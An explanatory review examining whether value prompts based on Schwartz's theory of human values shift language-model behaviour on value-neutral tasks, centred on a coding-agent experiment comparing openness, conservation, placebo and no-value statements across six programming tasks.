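# Whether value prompts reveal inherent biases in language models on value-neutral tasks

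## What a value prompt is and what a shift could mean

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and writes replies to instructions, called prompts. A value prompt tells the model to hold or prioritise a stated value, such as caution, novelty or the welfare of others. It would be unsurprising if a value prompt changed what a model writes about charity or immigration. A change is harder to explain when the task has no moral content, such as writing a packing algorithm or answering a chemistry question. The model may already have had a bias, it may have learned in training to link a value with a way of working, or it may just be reacting to the extra text, whatever it says.

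An experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) shows the difficulty. A coding agent, a language model that writes, tests and revises programs on its own, worked on a programming contest problem. Its program had to draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that enclosed as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible, and was scored only on the fish enclosed. One version of the agent's instructions included a single sentence stating that it had no inherent values. A second included a passage on openness to change that recommended "the bold transformation" over "the safe incremental tweak", and a third included a passage on conservation that recommended "the smallest, most-verified step that completes the task". The finished programs averaged 550,220 points with the no-values sentence, 571,927 with the openness passage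 and 511,544 with the conservation passage.

### Schwartz's ten values

A value prompt assigns a model a value profile, which is a set of values and their relative weights. Researchers also measure a model's profile by scoring its answers to a questionnaire. Much of this research borrows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which is the source of the terms openness to change and conservation. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations and differ in importance from person to person. He derives ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of dealing with other people, and the survival needs of groups.

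| Higher-order type | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Shared by openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success through shown competence |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
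| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of conduct that might upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

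Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so people who honour tradition usually find it easy to conform. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs. Two axes summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Hedonism belongs partly to two of the four groups these axes define, so researchers who want to keep the groups separate have to choose one for it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) puts it under openness as an explicit convention. Samples from 67 countries support the circular structure, although individuals differ widely in which values they rank highest. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values.

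The theory suits experiments on language models because each higher-order type of value has an opposite, so a researcher can compare a value prompt with its opposite as well as with no value prompt. The theory also treats values as goals that apply across situations. A person who values security should value it at work as well as at home, so there is some reason to think a security prompt could affect how a model writes a program.

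### Whether value prompts take hold

Value prompts differ in how much detail they give. Liang and colleagues wrote over 130 words for each value, much of it advice on how to work. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used two-sentence descriptions. The one for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and mentions prestige and control over people and resources. This is also a persona prompt, meaning text that tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person. Many persona prompts don't state any values, such as one that tells a model to answer as a 40-year-old carpenter who likes fishing. Even a value prompt usually specifies only a small part of the profile.

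In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a standard 57-item questionnaire, 300 times for each kind of prompt. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how much it resembles that person. One kind of prompt contained only the rating instructions. Others added a name, demographic facts or a short persona that the model had written earlier. The prompt they call a Value Anchor told the model to answer as a person with one stated commitment, such as obeying all rules and laws.

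With the bare instructions, the models' answers did not follow the pattern of human answers. GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first among the 19 values and caring for close others 18th, while people rank them 16th and first. To measure the fit, Rozen and colleagues mapped the correlations among values onto a plane and summed the squared distances between each model's map and the human one. The human map is roughly Schwartz's circle. The sum was between 0.42 and 0.92 for the bare instructions and between 0.10 and 0.23 for the Value Anchor. Prompts with names or demographic facts mostly fitted the human data less well than the anchor did, though a demographic description fitted slightly better for one model at one setting.

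The good fit must come from associations between values that the models acquired in training, and this bears directly on neutral tasks. The prompt mentioned only the anchored value, which scored highest, but its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance from the anchor. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, saw a similar spread when they instilled values through a mixture of training and prompting. Models pushed towards creativity also expressed innovation, and models pushed towards justice also expressed fairness. A prompt alone had almost no effect on models without training in following instructions, but it raised the share of replies expressing the target value from under 3% to 54% in one instruction-trained model.

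Yehudai and colleagues extended the comparison with humans from values to behavior. Seven models answered more than five million questions, most of them under one of ten value prompts. The researchers calculated how each value correlates with choices of charity, helpfulness, personality traits and everyday habits, then compared these correlations with those from human studies. Average agreement between the two sets ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 across models. Agreement was highest for a game about keeping or giving away a small sum of money (0.78) and lowest for a scale of helpfulness (0.39), where one small model showed none. The structure of values in the simulated population matched that of humans best when models with no value prompt represented the roughly 53% of people who have no single dominant value.

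Most of this evidence about behaviour comes from models' reports on themselves. One questionnaire asks respondents how often they did certain things over the past year, but a language model has no such past year to report on. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-description with action more directly. Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had next to no effect on whether they changed their answers to moral dilemmas to match a user's opinion. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values that ten models professed on a questionnaire and those they chose in everyday dilemmas, compared with 0.4 for people. In a further test of four models, accuracy in picking the option that fits a given value was lower when the model had to play a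 person who holds that value than when it simply had to select the option. The premise that value prompts work is therefore well supported for questionnaires but less so for action. A questionnaire cannot settle whether they affect the choice of an algorithm.

### Tasks with no value in them

A task is value-neutral if its success criterion doesn't refer to any moral, political or personal value. A model can still approach such a task boldly or cautiously, and how much this matters depends on how many acceptable answers the task has.

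Exam questions have correct answers, so a shift means that the model gets more questions right, gets fewer right, or gets different ones wrong. *More Than Just Style* (2026) gives an example using personality prompts instead of value prompts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a small Llama model scored 82.3% with no personality prompt, 78.6% with a personality labelled T (thinking, in the Myers–Briggs typology) and 76.6% with one labelled F (feeling). Every lost point is an error that a difference in personality can't justify. Such losses are not inevitable, since scores on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics problems barely changed when Arora and colleagues instilled values in eight models.

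The fish problem is an open-design task, meaning that its score is neutral but many acceptable approaches can score well. All the programs that the agent wrote under openness searched over free-form cells or used a technique based on cutting graphs, while all those it wrote under conservation searched only over columns. The contest permits any of these approaches, so a shift from one to another is a choice. That shift could leave the score unchanged, so a researcher who looks only at scores may miss it. A value prompt also has more room to influence the agent's decisions here, because the score does not determine which part of the program to rewrite or when to stop.

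The same freedom makes bias harder to define, because program design has no equivalent of an exam's answer key to establish what an unbiased model would do. A model that always writes elaborate solutions is biased only relative to some baseline, perhaps what human programmers write or the simplest program that scores equally well.

### What to subtract

A shift is a difference between two conditions:

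shift = behaviour under the value prompt − behaviour under the comparison condition

So the size of a shift depends as much on the comparison as on the prompt. For openness on the fish problem, there are three ways to calculate the shift by subtraction from Liang and colleagues' figures.

| Comparison condition | Average score in that condition | Shift for openness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the agent has no values | 550,220 | +21,707 |
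| Placebo prompt | 549,616 | +22,311 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | +60,383 |

Subtracting the results of a condition with no value prompt gives the total effect of adding the prompt, whichever part of its text is responsible. Someone deciding whether to add a value prompt needs this figure. But measuring it requires a baseline with no instructions about values, and the baseline in this experiment includes the sentence "You do not have any inherent values." The agent might behave differently without it.

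A placebo prompt is added text that is similar in form and length to a value prompt but names no relevant value. Liang and colleagues wrote one about loving late-afternoon light and the smell of rain on warm stone. It has 132 words, and their openness statement has 133. Subtracting the placebo's effect from the openness statement's effect removes the part due to length and layout, and what remains is due to the statement's content.

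An opposed-pair contrast measures the difference between behaviour under a value and under its opposite, using prompts of the same form, to show whether the direction of the value matters. The 60,000-point difference here is large because it combines a rise of about 22,000 points from the no-values score under openness with a fall of about 39,000 under conservation. The contrast alone doesn't show how the points divide between the two. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) has the same limit. It compares prompts for high and low conscientiousness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and finds a very large gap of 1.78 standard deviations. The gap could mean that a conscientious persona improves the answers, or equally that a model told to be careless gives worse ones.

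A value prompt can appear to help or hurt depending on what it is compared with. In the ARC-Easy example, the Llama model's answers under personality T score 3.75 percentage points lower than its answers with no prompt, but 1.95 points higher than its answers under personality F.

### Lean, association or artefact

The strongest conclusion one could draw from a shift is that the model has an "inherent bias" in the sense of a default lean, a systematic tilt in what it does with no value or persona prompt. Models do have leans of some kind. The model in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) tilted slightly towards universalism and stimulation when told only to hold a conversation and generate a short response. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested made nearly identical choices in everyday dilemmas without an assigned value, with correlations of 0.99 or more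 for every pair.

But a shift is poor evidence for a lean, because it is the difference between two scores, at most one of which is the model's default. A lean should be visible before anyone adds a value prompt. It should also make the shifts unequal, because a prompt for the value the model already favours should change little and a prompt for the opposite value should change a lot. Conservation did move the fish scores further than openness did, as one would expect if the model leans towards openness. However, a score near the top of a task's range has less room to rise than to fall, so the scoring alone might produce the same pattern.

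A learned association is a link, formed in training, between a value or a group of people and a kind of conduct. It affects the output only when the prompt brings up that value or group. For example, a model might write plain code by default but elaborate code whenever a prompt mentions openness, because openness and elaborate code appeared together in its training text. If a learned association explains the shift, the default should show no tilt and a placebo should produce no shift. The shift should also depend on the value's meaning, so a paraphrase of the value should have the same effect, a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle a similar effect, and the opposite value the reverse effect.

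If a conservation prompt recommends small, verified steps and the model takes them, it has followed an instruction, which doesn't require a hidden link between conservation and programming style. A prompt that only names the value is a cleaner test for an association, since the model has to supply the link. But it also influences the model less reliably. Yehudai and colleagues found that bare value names gave a less consistent value structure than full descriptions.

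A prompt artefact is a shift caused by the length, wording, position or mere presence of added text, regardless of which value the text names. If a shift is an artefact, a placebo should have as much effect as the value prompt, opposite values should push the same way, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should change or remove the effect. The ARC-Easy losses look at least partly like an artefact, since T and F both lowered accuracy. Even small changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers. Hyland, Newsham and Prince found in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* that shuffling the items of a value questionnaire, which has no bearing on anyone's values, reduced the number of value scales on which GPT-4o-mini answered with acceptable consistency from 16 to 13 out of 19. Replacing neutral wording with feminine wording significantly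 changed the scores on 8 of the 19 values. This second result is harder to classify, because the model may have learned to associate gender with certain values, in which case the wording carries meaning.

A shift can have several of these causes at once, and the comparison conditions help separate them. The advantage of openness over the no-values statement (21,707 points) equals its advantage over the placebo (22,311) plus the placebo's own effect (−604). The placebo's effect estimates how much length and layout contribute, and on the fish problem it is indistinguishable from zero. That leaves the content of the openness statement, but these comparisons don't separate the value it states from the working advice it gives.

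### Dispositions and their range

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a stated range of wordings, tasks and occasions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, explains the related distinction psychologists make between lasting traits and temporary states. The review uses "trait" and "value" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that there is a mind behind them. Attributing a disposition to a model doesn't require that claim either.

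A claim about a model's tendency has to state the range of conditions it covers, since most tendencies hold over some range and fail over a wider one. Hyland and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same questionnaire in five formats, including all the items at once, one item at a time, and a running conversation. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score for universal concern, roughly a commitment to justice and equality for everyone, stayed between 4.89 and 5.00, while the score for the security of society ranged from 1.71 to 4.28. The model's rating of the security of society therefore depended on the format, while it rated universal concern highly in all five, although scores so close to the maximum had little room to vary.

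A learned association can also be a conditional disposition: the model tends to write longer programs whenever a prompt expresses openness, in whatever words. A result from one wording on one problem can suggest such a disposition but can't establish it. Liang and colleagues also ran their value statements on five more tasks and rewrote two of the statements in different ethical terms, and the results were less uniform than those for the fish.

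## Value statements given to coding agents

The fish problem is one of six tasks in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the most direct test so far of whether stated values change how a model does neutral work. Between conditions, the text about values changes while the model, the task and the other instructions stay the same.

### How the loop works

Each run takes place in a workspace, a folder that at first holds a simple program for the task, a script for scoring programs on practice data, and an instruction file. The file contains the value statement, a list of fixed rules and a protocol for one round of work. A controlling program, the framework, then repeats this cycle fifteen times:

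1. The framework resets the workspace to the last version that the agent committed, meaning saved in the version-control system Git. It also restores the original value statement in the instruction file.
2. It opens a new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 5. The agent has no memory of earlier sessions and has to work out what happened from the files.
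3. The agent reads its log of recent work, chooses one change to the program, makes it and runs the scoring script.
4. The agent writes in the log what it changed and why, including any part its values played, and commits the result. The framework stops any session that reaches half an hour.

After the last cycle, the framework scores every committed version on held-out data. This data is kept outside the workspace so the agent can't tune its program to it.

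Under the protocol, the agent must choose "one change that most advances your values", and every text except the no-values sentence opens with an equivalent line. The fixed rules apply whatever the values are. For instance, the agent must not pass a test by weakening it or report a number it hasn't checked.

Liang and colleagues wrote one statement for each of Schwartz's four higher-order types, shortening self-enhancement and self-transcendence to "enhancement" and "transcendence".

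| Text | Words | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 133 | Keep several lines of attack open, prefer a rewrite or a different algorithm to a small adjustment, never regard the work as finished |
| Conservation | 137 | Tighten a parameter, guard an edge case or add a test, reuse proven approaches, stop once the problem is solved |
| Enhancement | 137 | Raise the measured score, beat the record that others set, keep control of the tools that produced the result |
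| Transcendence | 137 | Write code that a person could follow, apply one rule to every case, use only a fair share of a common machine |
| Placebo | 132 | Enjoy late-afternoon light, muted colours, birdsong and the turn of the seasons |
| No values | 7 | Nothing, beyond stating that the agent has no inherent values |

Each text went through ten runs on each task, which makes 360 runs and 5,400 agent sessions.

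### The tasks and the measure

All six are open-design tasks. The fish problem comes from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In Circle Packing, the agent's program fits a given number of circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and the held-out test uses numbers of circles that don't appear in the practice data. In Entity Matching, the program decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. In Symbolic Regression, the program looks for formulas that fit scientific data and still hold outside the range of the practice data. The last two tasks are games. In 2048, the player slides and merges numbered tiles. SZ-Tetris is a harder version of Tetris with only the S-shaped and Z-shaped pieces.

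Because these scores come in different units, Liang and colleagues report Cliff's delta, which measures how often the scores in one group exceed those in another. The calculation pairs every run under a value statement with every run in the comparison condition:

δ = (pairings where the value run scores higher − pairings where it scores lower) / all pairings

Comparing ten runs with ten others gives 100 pairings. Delta is the share of pairings in which the first group's run scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, so zero means an even split. On the fish problem, delta for openness against no values is +0.60. If there are no ties, the openness run scores higher in 80 pairings and lower in 20. Delta for openness against conservation is +1.00, which means that the worst openness run beat the best conservation run.

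Delta doesn't measure the size of each lead, so Liang and colleagues also compare the averages with a permutation test. The test shuffles the condition labels among the runs many times. The p value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one. Delta and the difference in averages can have opposite signs. On Symbolic Regression, transcendence has a delta of +0.36 against no values but a lower average (2.96 against 3.32). This can happen when a few runs score very differently from the rest.

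### Scores

The table gives Cliff's delta for each text against the no-values condition and, in the last column, for openness against conservation. Asterisks mark single-task differences with p below 0.05. For the pooled row, Liang and colleagues put the scores from all six tasks on a common scale before pairing the runs.

| Task | Openness | Conservation | Enhancement | Transcendence | Placebo | Openness against conservation |
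|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish problem (ALE-Bench) | +0.60* | −0.64* | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.12 | +1.00* |
| Circle Packing | +0.60* | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.56* | −0.26 | +0.72* |
| Entity Matching | +0.28 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.64 | +0.26 | +0.60* |
| Game 2048 | −0.10 | −0.46 | +0.20 | −0.88* | −0.50* | −0.02 |
| Symbolic Regression | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| SZ-Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | +0.30 | −0.16 | −0.16 | +0.54* |
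| All tasks pooled | +0.38 | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.58 |

A pooled delta of +0.38 means that an openness run beats a no-values run in about 69 out of 100 pairings. An openness run beats a conservation run in about 79 out of 100. The effects on fish problem scores are modest, with openness raising them by 4% and conservation lowering them by 7%, but the openness gain lifts the agent's average from below the score of the contest's human winner (566,997) to above it.

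The clearest result is the difference between openness and conservation, which is significant on four of the six tasks. Openness has the highest average on every task except Game 2048, where it comes third, but it scores significantly above the no-values condition on only two tasks. Conservation scores significantly below that condition only on the fish problem, and it has the second-highest average on Symbolic Regression. Transcendence significantly improves results on the circle task and significantly worsens them on Game 2048.

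The placebo also lowered scores in Game 2048, from an average of 126,177 to 103,561. A fondness for birdsong should have no bearing on how to write a game-playing program, so the drop may well be chance. Even if the placebo does nothing, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of six tests comes out significant. But the placebo may have a real effect. It asks the agent to pick the change to its code that most advances a taste for muted colours, and such a nonsensical instruction could distract the agent or push it towards odd choices.

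In Game 2048, scores were also lower with the placebo than with no values, which limits what one can conclude about values in this game. Transcendence had the study's largest loss against the no-values condition there (−0.88), but its loss against the placebo was smaller and not significant (−0.50, p = 0.069). Conservation runs scored somewhat higher than placebo runs, so their low scores aren't evidence that conservation itself is harmful.

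Liang and colleagues did not adjust their p values for the number of tests. Six texts make 15 pairs, which gives 90 comparisons across six tasks. Thirty of these have p below 0.05, where chance alone would produce four or five, so some of the texts do affect scores, but it is less certain which individual results are real. The Bonferroni correction, a common and strict remedy, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. When it is applied to the six comparisons of openness with conservation, the fish problem and Circle Packing remain significant, but Entity Matching and SZ-Tetris do not. When it is applied to the 30 comparisons with the no-values condition, only the transcendence result in Game 2048 remains significant, and that is the result the placebo puts in doubt. The pooled contrast between openness and conservation is more reliable because it draws on 60 runs on each side.

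Ten runs per condition is also a small number for work of this kind. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on another contest problem, with the same prompt and starting point. Each run's best score fell between 68.3 and 100.0, the lowest and highest of the eight, and the gaps remained after much more computing. When the researchers mapped the submitted programs by how they worked, each run's programs mostly clustered in one region, which they call an idea basin. The average of ten runs therefore depends heavily on how many of them happen to start with a good approach. In Liang and colleagues' data, too, the best and worst runs on a task are 3.7 to 6.0 standard deviations apart, much further than the averages for the different texts.

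### What the agents built

The programs differ more consistently in length than in score. On the fish problem, they averaged 1,771 lines of code with openness values, 949 with no values and 395 with conservation values. Openness programs were 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as no-values programs on every task. Conservation programs were shorter than no-values programs on every task, though by only one line in Entity Matching.

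Complexity followed much the same pattern. On the fish problem, cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, was 1,112 under openness, 550 with no values and 210 under conservation. A run cost about $31 under openness and $25 under conservation, a small gap given that the openness programs were more than four times as long.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether programs written under the same text resemble one another. They described each program by about two dozen measurements of its code, such as function length and nesting depth, and for each one found the five most similar programs on the same task. If the text made no difference, about 15% of these neighbours would have been written under the same text. After the last iteration, the share was between 23% and 38%, depending on the task. Much of this resemblance came from program length. After an adjustment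 for length, the share was between 19% and 29%. It was still above chance on most tasks, but in Circle Packing it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The text could affect the score by changing which algorithms agents choose. On the fish problem, openness and conservation agents used entirely different families of search, while agents given the other texts used a mixture. Within each of those mixed conditions, programs that searched over free-form cells or used graph cuts scored higher on average than programs that searched only over columns. So conservation probably lowered the score by keeping agents on column search. In Circle Packing, most agents used the same method for improving a single arrangement of circles. Most openness programs added a stage that kept a population of arrangements or recombined parts of them, and no final conservation program did this. Openness averaged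 4.85 and conservation 3.30, on a scale where each additional point means coming ten times closer to the best known packing.

Longer programs tended to score higher, with an average correlation of +0.29 across tasks, +0.54 on the fish problem and almost none in Game 2048. But no experiment in the study varied length alone, so these correlations don't show that making a program longer makes it better. Longer programs also have a drawback in maintainability, which the score doesn't measure. Language models acting as code reviewers rated the openness programs on the fish and circle tasks as harder to maintain, on average, than the conservation programs.

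### How much freedom the task leaves

If values work by influencing the choices a task leaves open, they should matter less when it leaves fewer. Liang and colleagues tested this with a second, restricted version of Game 2048. In the main version, the agent writes the whole game-playing program. In the restricted version, it receives a finished search engine that looks ahead through possible moves and averages over the random tiles that may appear. The agent can adjust settings such as search depth and the weights for judging a position, but it can't replace the engine.

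The spread between conditions is the gap between the highest and lowest average, divided by the standard deviation of all final scores. It was 1.81 with the editable player and 0.70 with the fixed engine. If the texts had no effect, six averages of ten runs each would typically span about 0.8 standard deviations. The spread with the fixed engine is therefore no larger than expected from chance, while the spread with the editable player is well above that.

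This supports the idea that freedom matters, but the evidence comes from only one game. Openness and conservation scored about equally in Game 2048 (δ = −0.02), so the comparison can't show that freedom widens the gap between them, which is the study's main finding. The large spread in the editable version comes instead from the difference between enhancement, which scored highest, and transcendence, which scored lowest. The small spread with the fixed engine may also have a simpler explanation. Average scores hardly changed from one iteration to the next, so perhaps there was little left to improve under any text.

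### Rewordings, self-edited values and weaker models

In variations on the fish problem, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness and conservation statements to fit three ethical theories, phrasing them as rules (deontology), outcomes to weigh (utilitarianism) or character traits (virtue ethics). They also let agents edit their own value statements, and they tried the original statements on two cheaper Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

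| Version | Openness | Conservation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements, Opus 5 | 571,927 | 511,544 | 60,383 |
| Written as rules | 559,659 | 478,644 | 81,015 |
| Written as outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 | 36,667 |
| Written as character | 566,676 | 519,751 | 46,925 |
| Agent may edit the statement | 557,242 | 536,851 | 20,391 |
| Original statements, Sonnet | 478,869 | 393,062 | 85,807 |

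Every rewording of openness scored above the no-values average of 550,220, and every rewording of conservation scored below it. The exact wording changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The rule and outcome versions of openness scored significantly lower than the original, so a researcher who started with either would have reported a gain about half as large or smaller. The rewordings are also longer than the originals, at around 170 words, so the smaller gain may not be due to the change of ethical style.

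When agents could revise their values and carry the revisions forward, the gap shrank to a third of its size. The score for the openness text fell significantly, the score for the conservation text rose significantly, and the other scores did not change detectably. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become much longer and highly specific to the task, as agents tended to turn them into notes on how to solve the fish problem. The contrast in the main experiment therefore depends partly on the framework restoring the original text before every session.

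The gap between openness and conservation persists on Sonnet, where it is larger in points than on Opus 5, but disappears on Haiku, where the two averages are close together. Haiku's scores stayed nearly flat over the fifteen iterations, with openness ending at 292,861. An agent that can barely improve its program under any instructions has little opportunity to do so boldly or cautiously, so the result doesn't show that Haiku lacks a link between values and programming that the larger models have.

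### Added text and default habits

A prompt artefact can't easily explain the shifts on the fish problem and in Circle Packing. Compared with the placebo, openness scored significantly higher on both tasks and on SZ-Tetris, and conservation scored significantly lower on the fish problem. The placebo's 130 words of irrelevant text also didn't make agents write much longer programs on five of the six tasks, where placebo programs were within 10% of the length of no-values programs. On Entity Matching, placebo programs averaged 2,182 lines, compared with 507 for no-values programs, though they were only slightly more complex. An artefact remains possible in Game 2048.

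The no-values sentence might lower scores, because it contradicts the protocol's requirement that each change advance the agent's values. Some outside evidence suggests that it does not on the fish problem. The public ALE-Bench leaderboard lists a score of 549,790 for the same model after sixteen rounds of ordinary refinement, which is practically the same as the no-values average. No similar check exists for the other five tasks.

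Coding agents seem to have a habit that openness might correct. According to *SwarmResearch* (2026), long-running agents tend to settle quickly on one approach and then spend hours on small edits, which is much like what the conservation statement recommends. If Claude Opus 5 works this way by default, it leans towards conservation when it programs, and an openness statement should change its behaviour more than a conservation statement does.

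The data from Liang and colleagues are inconclusive because different measures give different results. On all six tasks, no-values programs are closer in length to conservation programs than to openness programs, which suggests a lean towards conservation. On the fish problem, however, their scores are closer to those of openness programs. A real lean could produce both results, since a longer program need not score higher, but so could peculiarities of the two scales.

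Even a clear tilt towards small steps could come from the loop the agent runs in rather than from the model. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) examined this possibility in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, using an agent that spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. After each of roughly a hundred experiments, the agent kept its change if the result improved and discarded it otherwise. Any agent that follows this rule will appear cautious, whatever its own tendencies. When they gave the agent access to the literature and permission to edit code, the share of its proposals that altered the code rose from a few percent to about three quarters, even though the model was the same.

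Safdar and Saadeldin found some caution that the rule could not explain. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only safe proposals for several rounds, although it was free to try another bold one. They present their division between the workflow's effects and the model's as a hypothesis, since it rests on one run of one agent without a controlled comparison. Liang and colleagues use a similar loop, in which the agent makes one change per session and a gain counts only if the program passes a check. Their agents start every session with an empty history, however, which removes one source of the habit. Cai and colleagues found that agents scored higher when the researchers periodically erased their conversation history and kept their files. Showing that the remaining tilt comes from the model would require varying the loop while keeping the value text the same.

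### Values or working advice

The results on the fish and circle tasks show that the content of the statements matters. The harder problem is that much of this content is working advice. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) distinguishes values from narrower things, such as norms and attitudes, because values apply across situations. The openness and conservation statements instead recommend particular steps in programming, which a senior programmer could recommend to a junior colleague without mentioning values.

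Coding agents readily follow advice of this sort. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on real software problems, with and without the instruction files that many projects now include for them. The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. However, the files had no significant effect on the share of problems solved. The value statements similarly produced consistent changes in the programs, but their effect on scores was inconsistent.

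Several details of the study by Liang and colleagues would make sense if the agents were simply following advice. An agent that keeps several approaches open will probably write more code than one that stops when the problem is solved. The main advice in the enhancement statement is to raise the measured score, which the task already requires, and enhancement has a pooled effect close to zero. The ethical rewordings preserve the direction of the effect, but they also keep the advice. The rule version of openness, for example, includes the instruction that the agent "MUST take the bold transformation". The rewordings can therefore rule out a dependence on particular phrases without showing that the value itself contributes to the effect.

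Two other statements in the study are closer to advice without a value. An AI research agent distilled them from papers on artificial intelligence. One includes advice to extend a verified base rather than rebuild it from nothing, much like the conservation statement. Agents given this statement averaged 535,856 on the fish problem, between the averages for the conservation statement and for no values. This is consistent with cautious advice alone lowering the score, but the difference from the no-values condition is not significant (p = 0.185), and the statement also contains other recommendations.

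The objection has limits, because the statements also contain sentences that express values, such as the one in the openness text that places value on "transformation itself", and the data don't show that these sentences had no effect. Schwartz's values are also abstract, so anyone applying them to programming has to spell out what they mean there. But in this study the researchers made that connection when they drafted the statements, with some help from AI tools that included Claude Code, whereas in a learned association it would have to come from the model. Claude may well associate openness with ambitious rewrites, but an agent without that association could have produced the same programs by following the file's recommendations.

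Of the three readings, the main contrast therefore still supports only a learned association, and it supports that no better than it supports the explanation that the model simply followed instructions. Testing two other statements could help separate these explanations. One would only name the value, and the other would recommend rewrites and new algorithms without mentioning any value. If programs also grew longer when the statement only named the value, the model itself would have connected the value with longer programs.

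## Value leanings in numerical estimates and everyday tasks

Even the baseline in the coding experiment mentions values, so it can't show what the agent does by default. Researchers have looked for default leanings in plain requests for numerical estimates and for help with everyday tasks, such as choosing a flight.

### Averages, ideals and samples

When a question has many possible answers, a model could favour the common ones or the good ones. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, proposed that models do both, even when nobody asks what is good. They first tested this on forty everyday quantities from an earlier study of people, such as hours of television watched in a day or lies told in a week, and later on 500. In separate conversations, they asked GPT-4 for the average, for the ideal, and simply for the number. They call the last answer the sample,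 and they measure its drift as follows:

α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so α is positive when the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α is 0.11, about 7% of the distance from the average to the ideal.

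Of the 500 quantities, 444 produced usable answers with an average different from the ideal. For 304 of these, or 68%, the sample fell on the same side of the average as the ideal, where chance would give half. In all five pairs of Llama models, this share was higher for the version trained to follow instructions than for the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The largest base model still reached 73%, so instruction training can't be the only source of the drift. In a medical version, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. For 26 of the lists, its estimate fell on the same side of its average as its ideal, which was usually shorter than the average.

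These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran the forty quantities at temperature zero, where a model gives its most likely answer. All forty samples were between 2 and 4, although the averages ranged from half a computer crash a week to 2,500 calories a day. GPT-4's sample for daily calories was 4, which counts as a drift towards the ideal of 2,000 because it is below the average. Seven of the forty quantities had an average equal to the ideal. For the other 33, GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side 23 times, and always answering 3 would have put 24 on that side. Many of the quantities are vices with an ideal of zero, so any habit of giving small numbers looks like a preference for virtue. The count for the 500 quantities uses the same measure and may have the same problem.

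Skewed distributions are another possible cause. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that when the distribution of a model's possible outputs has a long tail, the mean can be far from the most likely output. A few people collect many parking tickets and most collect none, so a typical driver has fewer tickets than the average without any influence from an ideal. Recovery times probably have a long tail too.

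The average in the formula is also the model's own estimate, which may be wrong, so a sample that drifts from it has not necessarily drifted from the true average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares newer models with outside data on a different question, how norms changed over twenty years. The correlation between the model's estimates and the change measured in two surveys covering 26 societies was 0.24 for GPT-5 and zero for GPT-5.4.

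### A made-up hobby with grades

Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided most of these problems by inventing a hobby, glubbing, that a model can't have learned about in training. Their prompt listed the hours each of a hundred people spent glubbing, with a grade from A+ to D− for each number. The hours came from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. They then asked GPT-4 to "pick a sample number" of glubbing hours or, in separate runs, to report the average.

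The prompt came in three versions. In the first, doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible, and longer hours earn better grades. In the second, doctors warn of serious health risks, and shorter hours earn better grades. The third doesn't mention doctors and gives the best grades to hours near the mean. The researchers ran each version a hundred times, then repeated the experiment with numbers that clustered around two peaks.

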